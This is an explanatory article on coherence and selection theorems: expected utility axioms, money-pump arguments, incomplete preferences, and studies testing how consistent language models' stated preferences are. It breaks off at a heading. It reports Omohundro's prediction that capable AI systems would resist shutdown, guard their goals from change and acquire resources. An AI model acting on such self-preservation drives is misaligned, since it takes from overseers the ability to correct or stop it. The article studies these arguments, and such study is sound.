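# Coherence and selection theorems as predictions about any capable AI system

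## What the theorems claim and how a theorem becomes a prediction

Coherence theorems and selection theorems are mathematical results about systems that make decisions. Coherence theorems link consistency among a system's choices to pursuing a single numerical objective or to avoiding needless losses. Selection theorems describe the kinds of system that a process such as training, evolution or a market will favour. Since about 2007, some AI safety researchers have used such results to investigate whether mathematics can establish what a capable AI system will be like before anyone knows how engineers will build it.

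The theorems are attractive because they do not depend on an AI system's architecture, meaning its components, how they connect and how engineers train it. An experiment on one neural network is evidence about that network and perhaps closely similar ones, whereas a theorem about choices applies to any neural network, chess program or committee that meets its assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether systems meet those assumptions.

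### Preference, utility, regret and the four axioms

Suppose a delivery drone chooses each morning between a short route over a hill and a long route around it. On the long route, the parcel always arrives, but late. On the short route, it arrives on time 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, and otherwise the parcel is lost. One day in five is foggy, and the drone receives an accurate forecast.

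To say that the drone prefers one option to another is to say only that it would choose that option if it had both. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reads preferences in this way because he wants to predict AI systems, not to describe their mental states. A utility is a number for how strongly an outcome counts in those choices. Let a punctual parcel count 10, a late one 6 and a lost one 0. The expected utility of a route is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

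EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

The long route is worth 6 on any day. The short route is worth 9 on a clear day and 5 in fog. A policy is a rule that determines what the drone does next from what it has observed and any goal it was given. The best policy is to take the short route on clear days and the long route in fog, which averages 8.4. Always taking the short route averages 8.2, so that policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, is 0.2.

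So far we have taken the utilities as given. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences alone. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and their theorem assumes four axioms about preferences between lotteries.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

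Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to a lottery with the same chance of B, and otherwise C. People often violate it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) gives a simplified version of a famous experiment, the Allais paradox. Most subjects choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair played only if a fair coin lands heads, so anyone who makes both choices violates independence.

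Continuity rules out outcomes so bad, or so good, that no probability can offset them. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of A is low enough. At some chance in between, the agent is indifferent, and that chance fixes B's utility relative to those of A and C. If the drone switches from the long route to the short one exactly when the chance of arriving on time passes 60%, then arriving late has a utility of 6 on a scale from 0 (lost) to 10 (on time).

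An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that such a function "represents" the agent's preferences. The utility scale is arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding a hundred to each changes no choice. Related theorems start from choices among acts whose outcomes have no specified probabilities, and derive both the probabilities and the utilities from those choices.

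### Representation, dominance and necessity

The von Neumann-Morgenstern result is a representation theorem, a proof that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising something, whatever mechanism produces them. The drone could make the same flights using a table with two entries, "clear: short" and "fog: long", without containing the number 6 or any other number. Bales distinguishes the claim that a system has an explicit utility function and calculates with it from the claim that it acts as if it did. Only the as-if claim follows from a representation theorem. The theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms, since it doesn't cover what happens to an agent that breaks them.

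Dominance arguments are meant to supply that reason. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. Yudkowsky's example is a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade if she values apples at all. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades. The best-known argument of this type is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

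Some dominance arguments also end in an as-if description. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about the number of lives saved. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, either the administrator's spending is consistent with a single price per life, or the same money could be moved around to save more people. The administrator need not have such a price in mind. They may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant and simply adjust the spending until no change would save more people.

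Writers use "coherence theorem" for two kinds of result. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a now-archived site for explanatory articles, describes both. One kind shows that an agent without consistent preferences must be executing dominated strategies, and the other shows that consistent behaviour maps onto a mathematical structure. Yudkowsky says his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such theorems exist, not proofs. For an actual theorem, he cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In his paraphrase, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or is strictly dominated by a strategy that does.

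Necessity results describe what a system must contain to perform well. The drone gives a small example. A drone that ignores the forecast can do no better than always taking the short route, so its average regret is at least 0.2. If a drone of any design has average regret below 0.2, its choices must therefore depend on the weather, and something in it must differ between clear days and foggy ones. The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) and a 2025 proof about world models in general agents are meant to establish similar conclusions on a much larger scale.

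### The steps from theorem to prediction

Predicting how a real machine will behave from any of these results requires bridging premises, which are further claims about training or the environment. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) sets out the usual argument in order to dispute it. The first premise, and the only one supposed to be mathematical, is that agents that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that it will be possible to represent those agents as maximising expected utility.

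Bales, also a critic, divides the argument more finely. His "exploitability" premise is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. "Avoidance" is the premise that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as cognitively capable as humans, will not be open to such losses. "Informativeness" is the premise that knowing this helps predict what the system will do. When necessity results are included, getting from a theorem to a prediction takes three steps.

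The system has to perform well enough across the range of environments that the theorem covers. The conclusion about the drone requires regret below 0.2 on that particular mixture of weather. A drone that works in a desert where fog never forms can have zero regret and carry no information about fog.

The training process also has to penalise the failure in question. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of an early argument of this type, points out that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Bales lists three pressures that could drive it: the work developers put into making systems competent, competition in which the more capable systems survive, and the use of AI to improve AI. But a general push towards competence may not remove every inconsistency. For example, a drone with circular preferences over the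 colour of its parcels loses nothing if nobody ever offers it a swap. In current machine learning, the pressure also acts within a training environment, so Bales suggests we should expect any approximation to expected-utility maximisation mainly in situations that resemble that environment.

Finally, the as-if description has to reveal something about mechanism or about future behaviour. Bales thinks that, for prediction, it does not matter whether the system literally contains a utility function. But the description may still fail to predict the next choice. Suppose the hospital administrator has accepted every option costing less than $500,000 per life and refused every option costing more than $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. Yudkowsky notes that prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit this record. If a new option costs $550,000 per life, the administrator would refuse it at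 the lower price and accept it at the higher one. The theorem establishes that some consistent price fits the past choices, but it does not determine which price will fit the next one.

Necessity results have an advantage here because their conclusions are already about what is inside the system. But they depend more on the claim that the system performs well.

### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's predictions

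Bales credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with first hinting at the coherence argument about AI. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work on microeconomics, with four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He gave a shorter version in a March 2008 conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). There he defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He said it did not matter whether the system was built with neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all were "subject to the same kinds of pressures".

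Omohundro's version of the expected utility theorem combines representation with dominance. Any agent, he said, must behave as if it maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence). Otherwise it is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit by its own values. His bridging premise is that a machine able to examine and rewrite itself would consider all its possible weaknesses and remove them where doing so does not take too many resources. Economic competitors and natural selection, by contrast, put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. The limit of this self-modification is a rational economic agent. He predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. It would also protect its utility function from change and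 acquire space, energy and matter, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied less on self-modification. In his 2015 Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the pressure towards coherence can come from any source, such as programmers who dislike seeing their system waste money, reinforcement learning, a fitness criterion, or the agent itself. Inconsistency leads to visible waste. Strong, general optimisation removes that waste when a better alternative takes little compute to find, even if nothing in the process is aimed at rationality itself.

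Yudkowsky predicted that humans will be unable to name, in advance, any large inconsistency in an advanced agent's behaviour, because the agent can also find and eliminate any that a human can foresee. This is narrower than the claim that advanced AI will be coherent, since perfect coherence would take too much computation. In his example, a reasoner is asked for the probability of an unproved theorem, then for the probability of the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it. The second answer may be higher because the lemma brought the proof to mind, which is impossible if the probabilities are consistent.

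He listed several ways this could fail. Some inconsistencies might be harmless and not worth even a little computing power to remove. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous hardware and then prevent it from improving itself. There might also be a better, unknown alternative to probability theory. On a related page he gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure, and he advised that no safe method of development should rely on coherence without further safeguards.

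### Wentworth's selection theorems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the link between theorem and selection process into a research programme. In *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), he defined a selection theorem as a result about which agent "type signatures" natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability will select for in some broad class of environments. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. Wentworth extends the term to agents, where it covers what data structures can represent an agent's parts, how those parts connect with each other and with the world, and how the abstract description relates to the underlying physical system.

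Coherence theorems are Wentworth's main illustration. They represent the agent as a utility function and a probability distribution, assume that it interacts with the world only through specified bets, and tie this description to the underlying machinery by behaviour alone. A selection theorem in this sense need not mention selection. It may prove only that every strategy without a given form is dominated. It is a further step to expect that selection will favour undominated strategies, all else equal. Wentworth also counts the good regulator theorem and the Kelly criterion as examples. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, the bettors who do best in the long run act as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money.

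DragonGod, a LessWrong user who reviewed the post, compared the ambition to complexity theory. Any program that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. The proof uses only the facts that n items have n! possible orders and that each comparison has two results, so we can know the bound holds without looking at the program's code.

Existing coherence theorems need much more than that. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a 2022 explainer by the LessWrong user adamk, lists the assumptions of a simplified version. The environment selects agents for how much they accumulate of some resource, which must be measurable and interchangeable. Every agent has a set of possible world states. Every action is a bet that uses up some of the resource now and may return some, depending on which state is actual. Every agent also has a component that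 chooses among these bets. Under these assumptions, the best decision-making component is equivalent to an expected-utility maximiser with respect to the resource.

Wentworth himself wrote that the assumptions and type signature of the coherence theorems are not quite the right form for real-world agents. In the discussion under his post, he called the implicit assumptions too strong to apply to humans, which in his view is why humans lack a utility function even though evolution selects against waste. He wanted theorems with weaker premises. DragonGod faulted three of the premises, namely that preferences never change, that they do not depend on how the agent reached its current state, and that they are complete. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" is the right category, citing the base versions of large language models, which are powerful but do not fit the traditional picture of an agent.

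## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

Transitivity has the simplest dominance argument of the axioms. The clearest violation is a cycle, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle can arise without a malfunction. Suppose a system chooses by majority vote among three components, which rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the system's preferences are cyclic even though each component's are transitive.

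In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms by trying to show that anyone who violates them would, in some possible situation, knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. He writes about rational choice in general, not machines, but he sets out in full the kind of argument that Omohundro and Yudkowsky sketched.

### The simple pump and the foresight objection

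Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences holds A and 100 units of money, and will pay 1 unit for any swap to an option it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A. The agent accepts, and now has C and 99 units. The trader offers B for C, which leaves the agent with B and 98 units, and then A for B, which leaves it with A and 97 units. The agent holds A again but is 3 units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

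The trader can charge for each swap because the agent prefers each new option by some margin. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would give up something, however little, to get the preferred one. The payment need not be money, but it must be something the agent cares about. He sees nothing irrational in an agent giving money away if it does not prefer having more of it.

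This agent loses because it treats each offer as if no other would follow. Suppose instead that it knows there will be exactly these three offers. It can then use backward induction, working out its last choice first and reasoning back from there. If it held B, it would pay to swap B for A, so swapping C for B would leave it with A and 97 units. It would rather keep C and 99 units, so it would refuse that swap. Swapping A for C at the start would therefore leave it with C, which it prefers to A. The agent pays 1 unit for C and refuses the next offer, so the pump fails.

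### A pump that defeats foresight

Gustafsson's repaired version, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump, turns foresight against the agent. The agent again holds A and 100 units and knows all the offers in advance. They come in this order, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

1. Pay 1 unit and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

An agent that refuses everything keeps A and all 100 units. But if the agent were offered C, it would accept, because it prefers C to A. So when it is offered B, it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. When the trader asks for the fee, then, it is choosing between A with 99 units and B with 100 units. It prefers A to B by more than 1 unit, so it pays. A longer sequence of the same kind can raise the price above $1,000,000.

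An older repair repeated any offer that the agent refused. This works only if the agent keeps trusting its own future choices even after it has made a mistake, which is doubtful, since a mistake is a reason to trust them less. The upfront pump avoids the problem because the choice reached by backward induction ends the sequence. The agent only has to choose rationally, and expect to choose rationally, at points it can reach without making a mistake.

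One reply to the money pump argument is to describe the outcomes more finely. Perhaps the agent prefers A to B but does not prefer "A for a fee, when I could have had it free" to B. Gustafsson answers that without some limit on such descriptions, any series of choices would count as consistent. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

Another response is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent plans at the start to refuse all three offers. Gustafsson replies that when this agent turns down C, it acts against its own preference at that moment, which is irrational. If it instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the pump because its preferences are no longer cyclic.

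These replies may be right about rationality, but they are less useful for predicting what a machine will do. A machine that refuses all three offers keeps A and its 100 units, whether or not its refusal was rational. A training process that penalises losing units could therefore produce an agent that sticks to plans and still has cyclic preferences. Gustafsson discusses a similar point about a different strategy, in which the agent avoids, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list at the start. A defender of the strategy had said that such agents at least escape exploitation. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational. He also constructs a more elaborate pump, with chance events, that works on these agents too.

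### The pump for independence

The money pump for the independence axiom works on people who make the choices in the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but when both chances are halved, they prefer the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million.

Suppose such an agent holds a ticket that depends on a fair coin. Heads gives it a 90% chance of $5 million and tails gives it nothing, so the ticket gives a 45% chance of $5 million overall. A trader offers to let the agent keep the ticket, with no further offers, for $100. If the agent refuses, the coin is tossed, and on heads the trader offers a certain $1 million in place of the 90% chance. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing to pay would give it a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers the ticket to that, even with $100 subtracted from the ticket's payoffs, so it pays. If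 it had refused both offers, it would have kept the same ticket for free, so it is $100 worse off however the coin lands.

Gustafsson's argument needs backward induction and an assumption he calls decision-tree separability. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent must therefore treat the offer as a plain choice between $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. An agent that still gave weight to the tails outcome it had avoided might refuse the swap, and then it would have no reason to pay the $100.

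This pump works only against agents whose preference reverses when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both options. Expected utility theory also rules out a milder violation, in which the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between a lottery containing A and the same lottery with B in place of A. Gustafsson handles this case by making A slightly worse, but still preferred to B. The agent should then prefer the lottery containing B to the one containing the worsened A, which is a full reversal, so the same pump applies.

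The extra step also assumes that preferences are transitive and complete, and that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse. Gustafsson defends completeness with a separate argument, which has been disputed more than the rest. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump, in which the trader collects a fixed payment and has a tiny chance of having to give anything in return.

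### What the pump predicts about a trained system

Gustafsson says he does not assume that money pumps are likely to arise. He holds that whether you are rational should not depend on the situation you are in, so a single possible money pump is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. His argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects.

But a prediction about a trained system depends heavily on how likely such trades are. A money pump can lead training to remove a cycle only if the system receives offers in roughly the right order, the resulting loss lowers its score, and removing the cycle is an easier fix than alternatives such as learning to refuse that kind of trader. An AI system trained to trade against opponents who look for weaknesses might meet all three conditions, but the argument would still apply only to cycles among the things it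 trades.

Developers train language models first to predict text, then to give answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. Nothing in that process obviously penalizes a model for cyclic preferences, such as preferring kayaks to horses, horses to parrots and parrots to kayaks. If language models turn out to have few cycles, the prediction that capable systems are consistent will have come true, but probably not because of money pumps. The models might, for instance, have learned a ranking from text by people who mostly agree that more money is better than less and that asteroid impacts are bad.

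### Cycles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran the best-known test on language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary, and asked which outcome each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they tested only a selection, concentrating on pairs where the preference looked close.

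A model that gives different answers to the same question does not have a simple preference, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

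P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.0, a kayak has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the model should pick the horse Φ(0.8), or 79%, of the time. If the means were equal, it would pick each half the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best matched the answers, then checked whether they predicted answers to pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

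They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how likely each model's preferences among them were to form a cycle. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The probability was lower for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

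Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models' preferences fit expected utility. They had the models compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with other outcomes. They used these choices to estimate each lottery's utility, then compared it with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true of lotteries whose probabilities weren't stated, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, whose utility was close to the average over the individual candidates. For these lotteries, the correlation between a model's MMLU score and the size of the gap was −0.68.

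The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, changes of phrasing and punctuation, different labels for the options, and prompts embedded in software-engineering logs.

The order of the options sometimes changed GPT-4o's choice. Between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first, but it picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order. The researchers concluded that the model expresses indifference by always picking the first option when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made utilities much better at predicting held-out answers. However, forced choice cannot distinguish between valuing two options equally and having no ranking of them.

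*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports the main result with newer models. It used the same method on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The models also passed checks for transitivity. Size mattered little here, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%.

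### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes does not show how a model would treat a slightly different list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by gradually improving the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each one into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for instance, would run from a deep recession to a mild one. After human validators revised some of the ladders, GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 ladders passed. Each tested model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives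 a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model.

The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves that never fall from one step to the next. For the three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer, the scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
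| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one both with and without it. Even with reasoning, the largest model scored slightly below Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model that got 60.0% without reasoning. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency does not simply grow with scale. They add that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

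The measure is so strict that a curve rising from 10% to 90% fails if it drops from 50% to 48% along the way. If each of the six steps independently had a 95% chance of not falling, only 74% of curves would pass, which is about what GPT-5.4-Mini achieved with reasoning. GPT-5.4's score of 41.3% corresponds to about 86% per step. Results were better on two less strict measures. The best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and a statistical test detected a trend in the expected direction in 77% of curves.

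The measure is lenient in that a completely flat curve passes. If a model always prefers the comparison statement, improving the other option doesn't change its choice, so the curve never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a significant trend.

Unclear ladders might explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet when it compared outcomes with the same outside statement, an improved outcome often did worse than the original. The researchers acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may have been too similar for models to tell apart.

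Failure rates also varied by topic. With reasoning on, models passed on 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom, so the training text contains conflicting values. But this comparison is weak evidence, because only four of the 100 ladders were about life and species and only three were about personal freedom.

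### Consistent about content, sensitive to presentation

Investment choices make it easier to separate what should matter from what should not. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose from pairs of portfolios, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

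The models were almost perfectly consistent on the economic content. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 on transitivity, and the other eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1. Buchanan and Foster say this matters because of money pumps. If a model that trades for somebody has cyclic preferences, the other party could use them to extract that person's money.

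The models did much worse when the presentation changed but the portfolios did not. When both options were the same portfolio, a model with no label bias would choose each half the time and score 1. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, so each nearly always picked the same label.

Another test added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. In the economists' statistical model of choice, this should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. A score of 0.5 for one pair means that the odds changed threefold, and the models' scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, so irrelevant changes mostly affect the choice when two options are nearly tied.

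### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the questions are. Three outcomes drawn at random from Mazeika and colleagues' list usually differ greatly in value. A model whose valuation of kayaks is uncertain can still reliably rank them above an asteroid strike. Cycles are likely only among near-ties, which random sets of three rarely contain. Ajayi and colleagues created near-ties, and then required six steps in a row to go the right way.

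A curve can also fail the monotonicity test without a preference cycle, because a money pump requires the model to choose each option over the next more than half the time. If step 4 of a ladder beats a statement in 95% of trials and step 5 beats it in 90%, the curve fails but there is no cycle. If the win rate instead fell from 55% to 45%, there would be a cycle, because the model would choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the statement, and the statement over step 5. The monotonicity scores do not distinguish these cases, so GPT-5.4's score of 41.3% does not mean that it has cyclic preferences on the other 58.7% of curves.

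A falling curve can even fit a Thurstonian model. Suppose the statement has a mean utility of 0 and step 4 has a mean of 1, both with a variance of 0.5. Step 4 then beats the statement 84% of the time. If step 5 has a higher mean, 1.2, but a variance of 1.5, it beats the statement only 80% of the time. The mean utilities are in the right order, and the dip occurs only because the model's utility for step 5 varies more.

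This example also bears on a critique of Mazeika and colleagues' method. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single ranking plus random noise can explain models' choices. The paper argues that if it can, a model that picks x over y and y over z at least half the time must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b violated this condition in choices about moral dilemmas. Models' choices also remained intransitive when the wording and order of the options were held fixed, so averaging over different prompts cannot be the only cause. However, the condition follows only if the noise is equally large for every outcome. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, and step 5 in the example above violates the condition even though one set of average utilities generates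 all the choices. The violations are therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but one with unequal noise might still explain the choices.

Researchers find larger problems when they ask models for amounts rather than choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $50 for headphones and $30 for a lamp, the person should need $20 to accept the lamp in place of the headphones. The models' answers departed from this arithmetic, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function summarises them faithfully. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that the order of preferences is more stable than their strength, since a model can rank headphones above lamps every time and still be inconsistent about the difference in value.

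Most of this evidence also concerns what models say they prefer, not what they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies their choices, cites a 2026 comparison of the two by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate internal consistency.

Averaging over the order of the options is a reasonable way to find a model's underlying ranking, but it can hide a weakness that a trader could exploit. GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car by picking whichever came first. Suppose it holds $3,000 and a trader offers to exchange the money for the car, listing the car first, then offers $2,990 for the car, listing the money first. If GPT-4o picks the first option both times, it loses $10, even though its averaged preferences contain no cycle. Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster all asked separate questions and never offered a model a series of trades, so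 their results do not show how often such a pump would work.

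## Incomplete preferences and the dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, the condition that an agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can fail to reliably pick one of two options without being indifferent between them, and that people who use coherence theorems to predict how AI will behave have overlooked this. Completeness can seem too obvious to need a defence because an agent that faces two options has to do something, and not reliably picking one can look like indifference.

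### Preference gaps and the pump for completeness

Thornley tests whether an agent is indifferent by making one of the options slightly better. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollars is indifferent, so an extra dollar in either pot settles the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not create one. In that case, the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either version of the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and a single gap violates completeness.

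The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. The agent starts with A+. A trader offers B for it, and the agent may accept, because it does not prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

This pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, because the agent has no preference for either swap and could refuse one of them without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. An agent that gave up A+ for B will then refuse A.

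The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose it turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. It would do that only if at least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to take Z, which goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But since it prefers X to Y, transitivity would then mean that it prefers X to Z, which contradicts the assumption that Z is not worse than X.

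Gustafsson's second pump relies on decision-tree separability, as his pump for independence did. If options that the agent can no longer reach don't matter, taking A instead of B cannot be irrational, even for an agent that once had A+. But swapping A+ for B and then B for A is irrational, so he concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. An agent should therefore keep A+ whenever giving it up would lead to a choice between B and A. With this requirement, he can construct a pump in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose.

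Thornley answers that predicting an AI system's behaviour requires a different premise, namely that advanced agents will in fact ignore options they can no longer reach. Agents that follow his rule don't ignore them. Gustafsson objects that resolute choosers act against their own preferences at the moment of choice, but that objection doesn't apply to these agents either, because they have no preference between B and A.

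### Memory, and whether the gaps close

To follow the rule, an agent has to remember what it turned down. If it has turned down both A+ and A, it only needs to remember A+, since anything worse than A is also worse than A+. It also has to recognise an inferior version of an old offer when somebody describes it differently. A language model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of earlier offers, so a trader could make the first swap in one conversation and the second in another. One commenter on Thornley's post added that memory uses resources, and that an agent might get better results by using them for something else.

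Another commenter found a case in which following the rule is a mistake. Suppose an agent turns down $5 in favor of a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $100, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers the agent $4, it must refuse under the rule, because $4 is worse than the $5 it turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

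Charlie Steiner, also in the comments, argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory of its past choices will look as if it had complete preferences. Thornley partly agreed. Once the agent has taken the egg and turned down the album, it must act as if it prefers the egg to a damaged album. But it can still lack a preference between the egg and the intact album, or between the egg and the album plus a dollar. He conceded that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete after it has made a wide enough variety of choices, but reaching that point might take a very long time or never happen.

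Even then, the agent's eventual ranking depends on the order of the offers. If one copy of the agent first took the egg and another first took the album, the two could end up with different rankings. We could therefore know that each will eventually look like an expected-utility maximiser without knowing what either will maximise.

A commenter named Lucius took Steiner's point further, arguing that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so only their behaviour matters. Thornley replied that we can't predict anything from behaviour alone until we say what the preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and may change its behaviour, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Thornley said that once we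 settle what an agent's preferences are about, we can tell from its behaviour whether it has gaps and follows the rule.

### What the cited theorems prove

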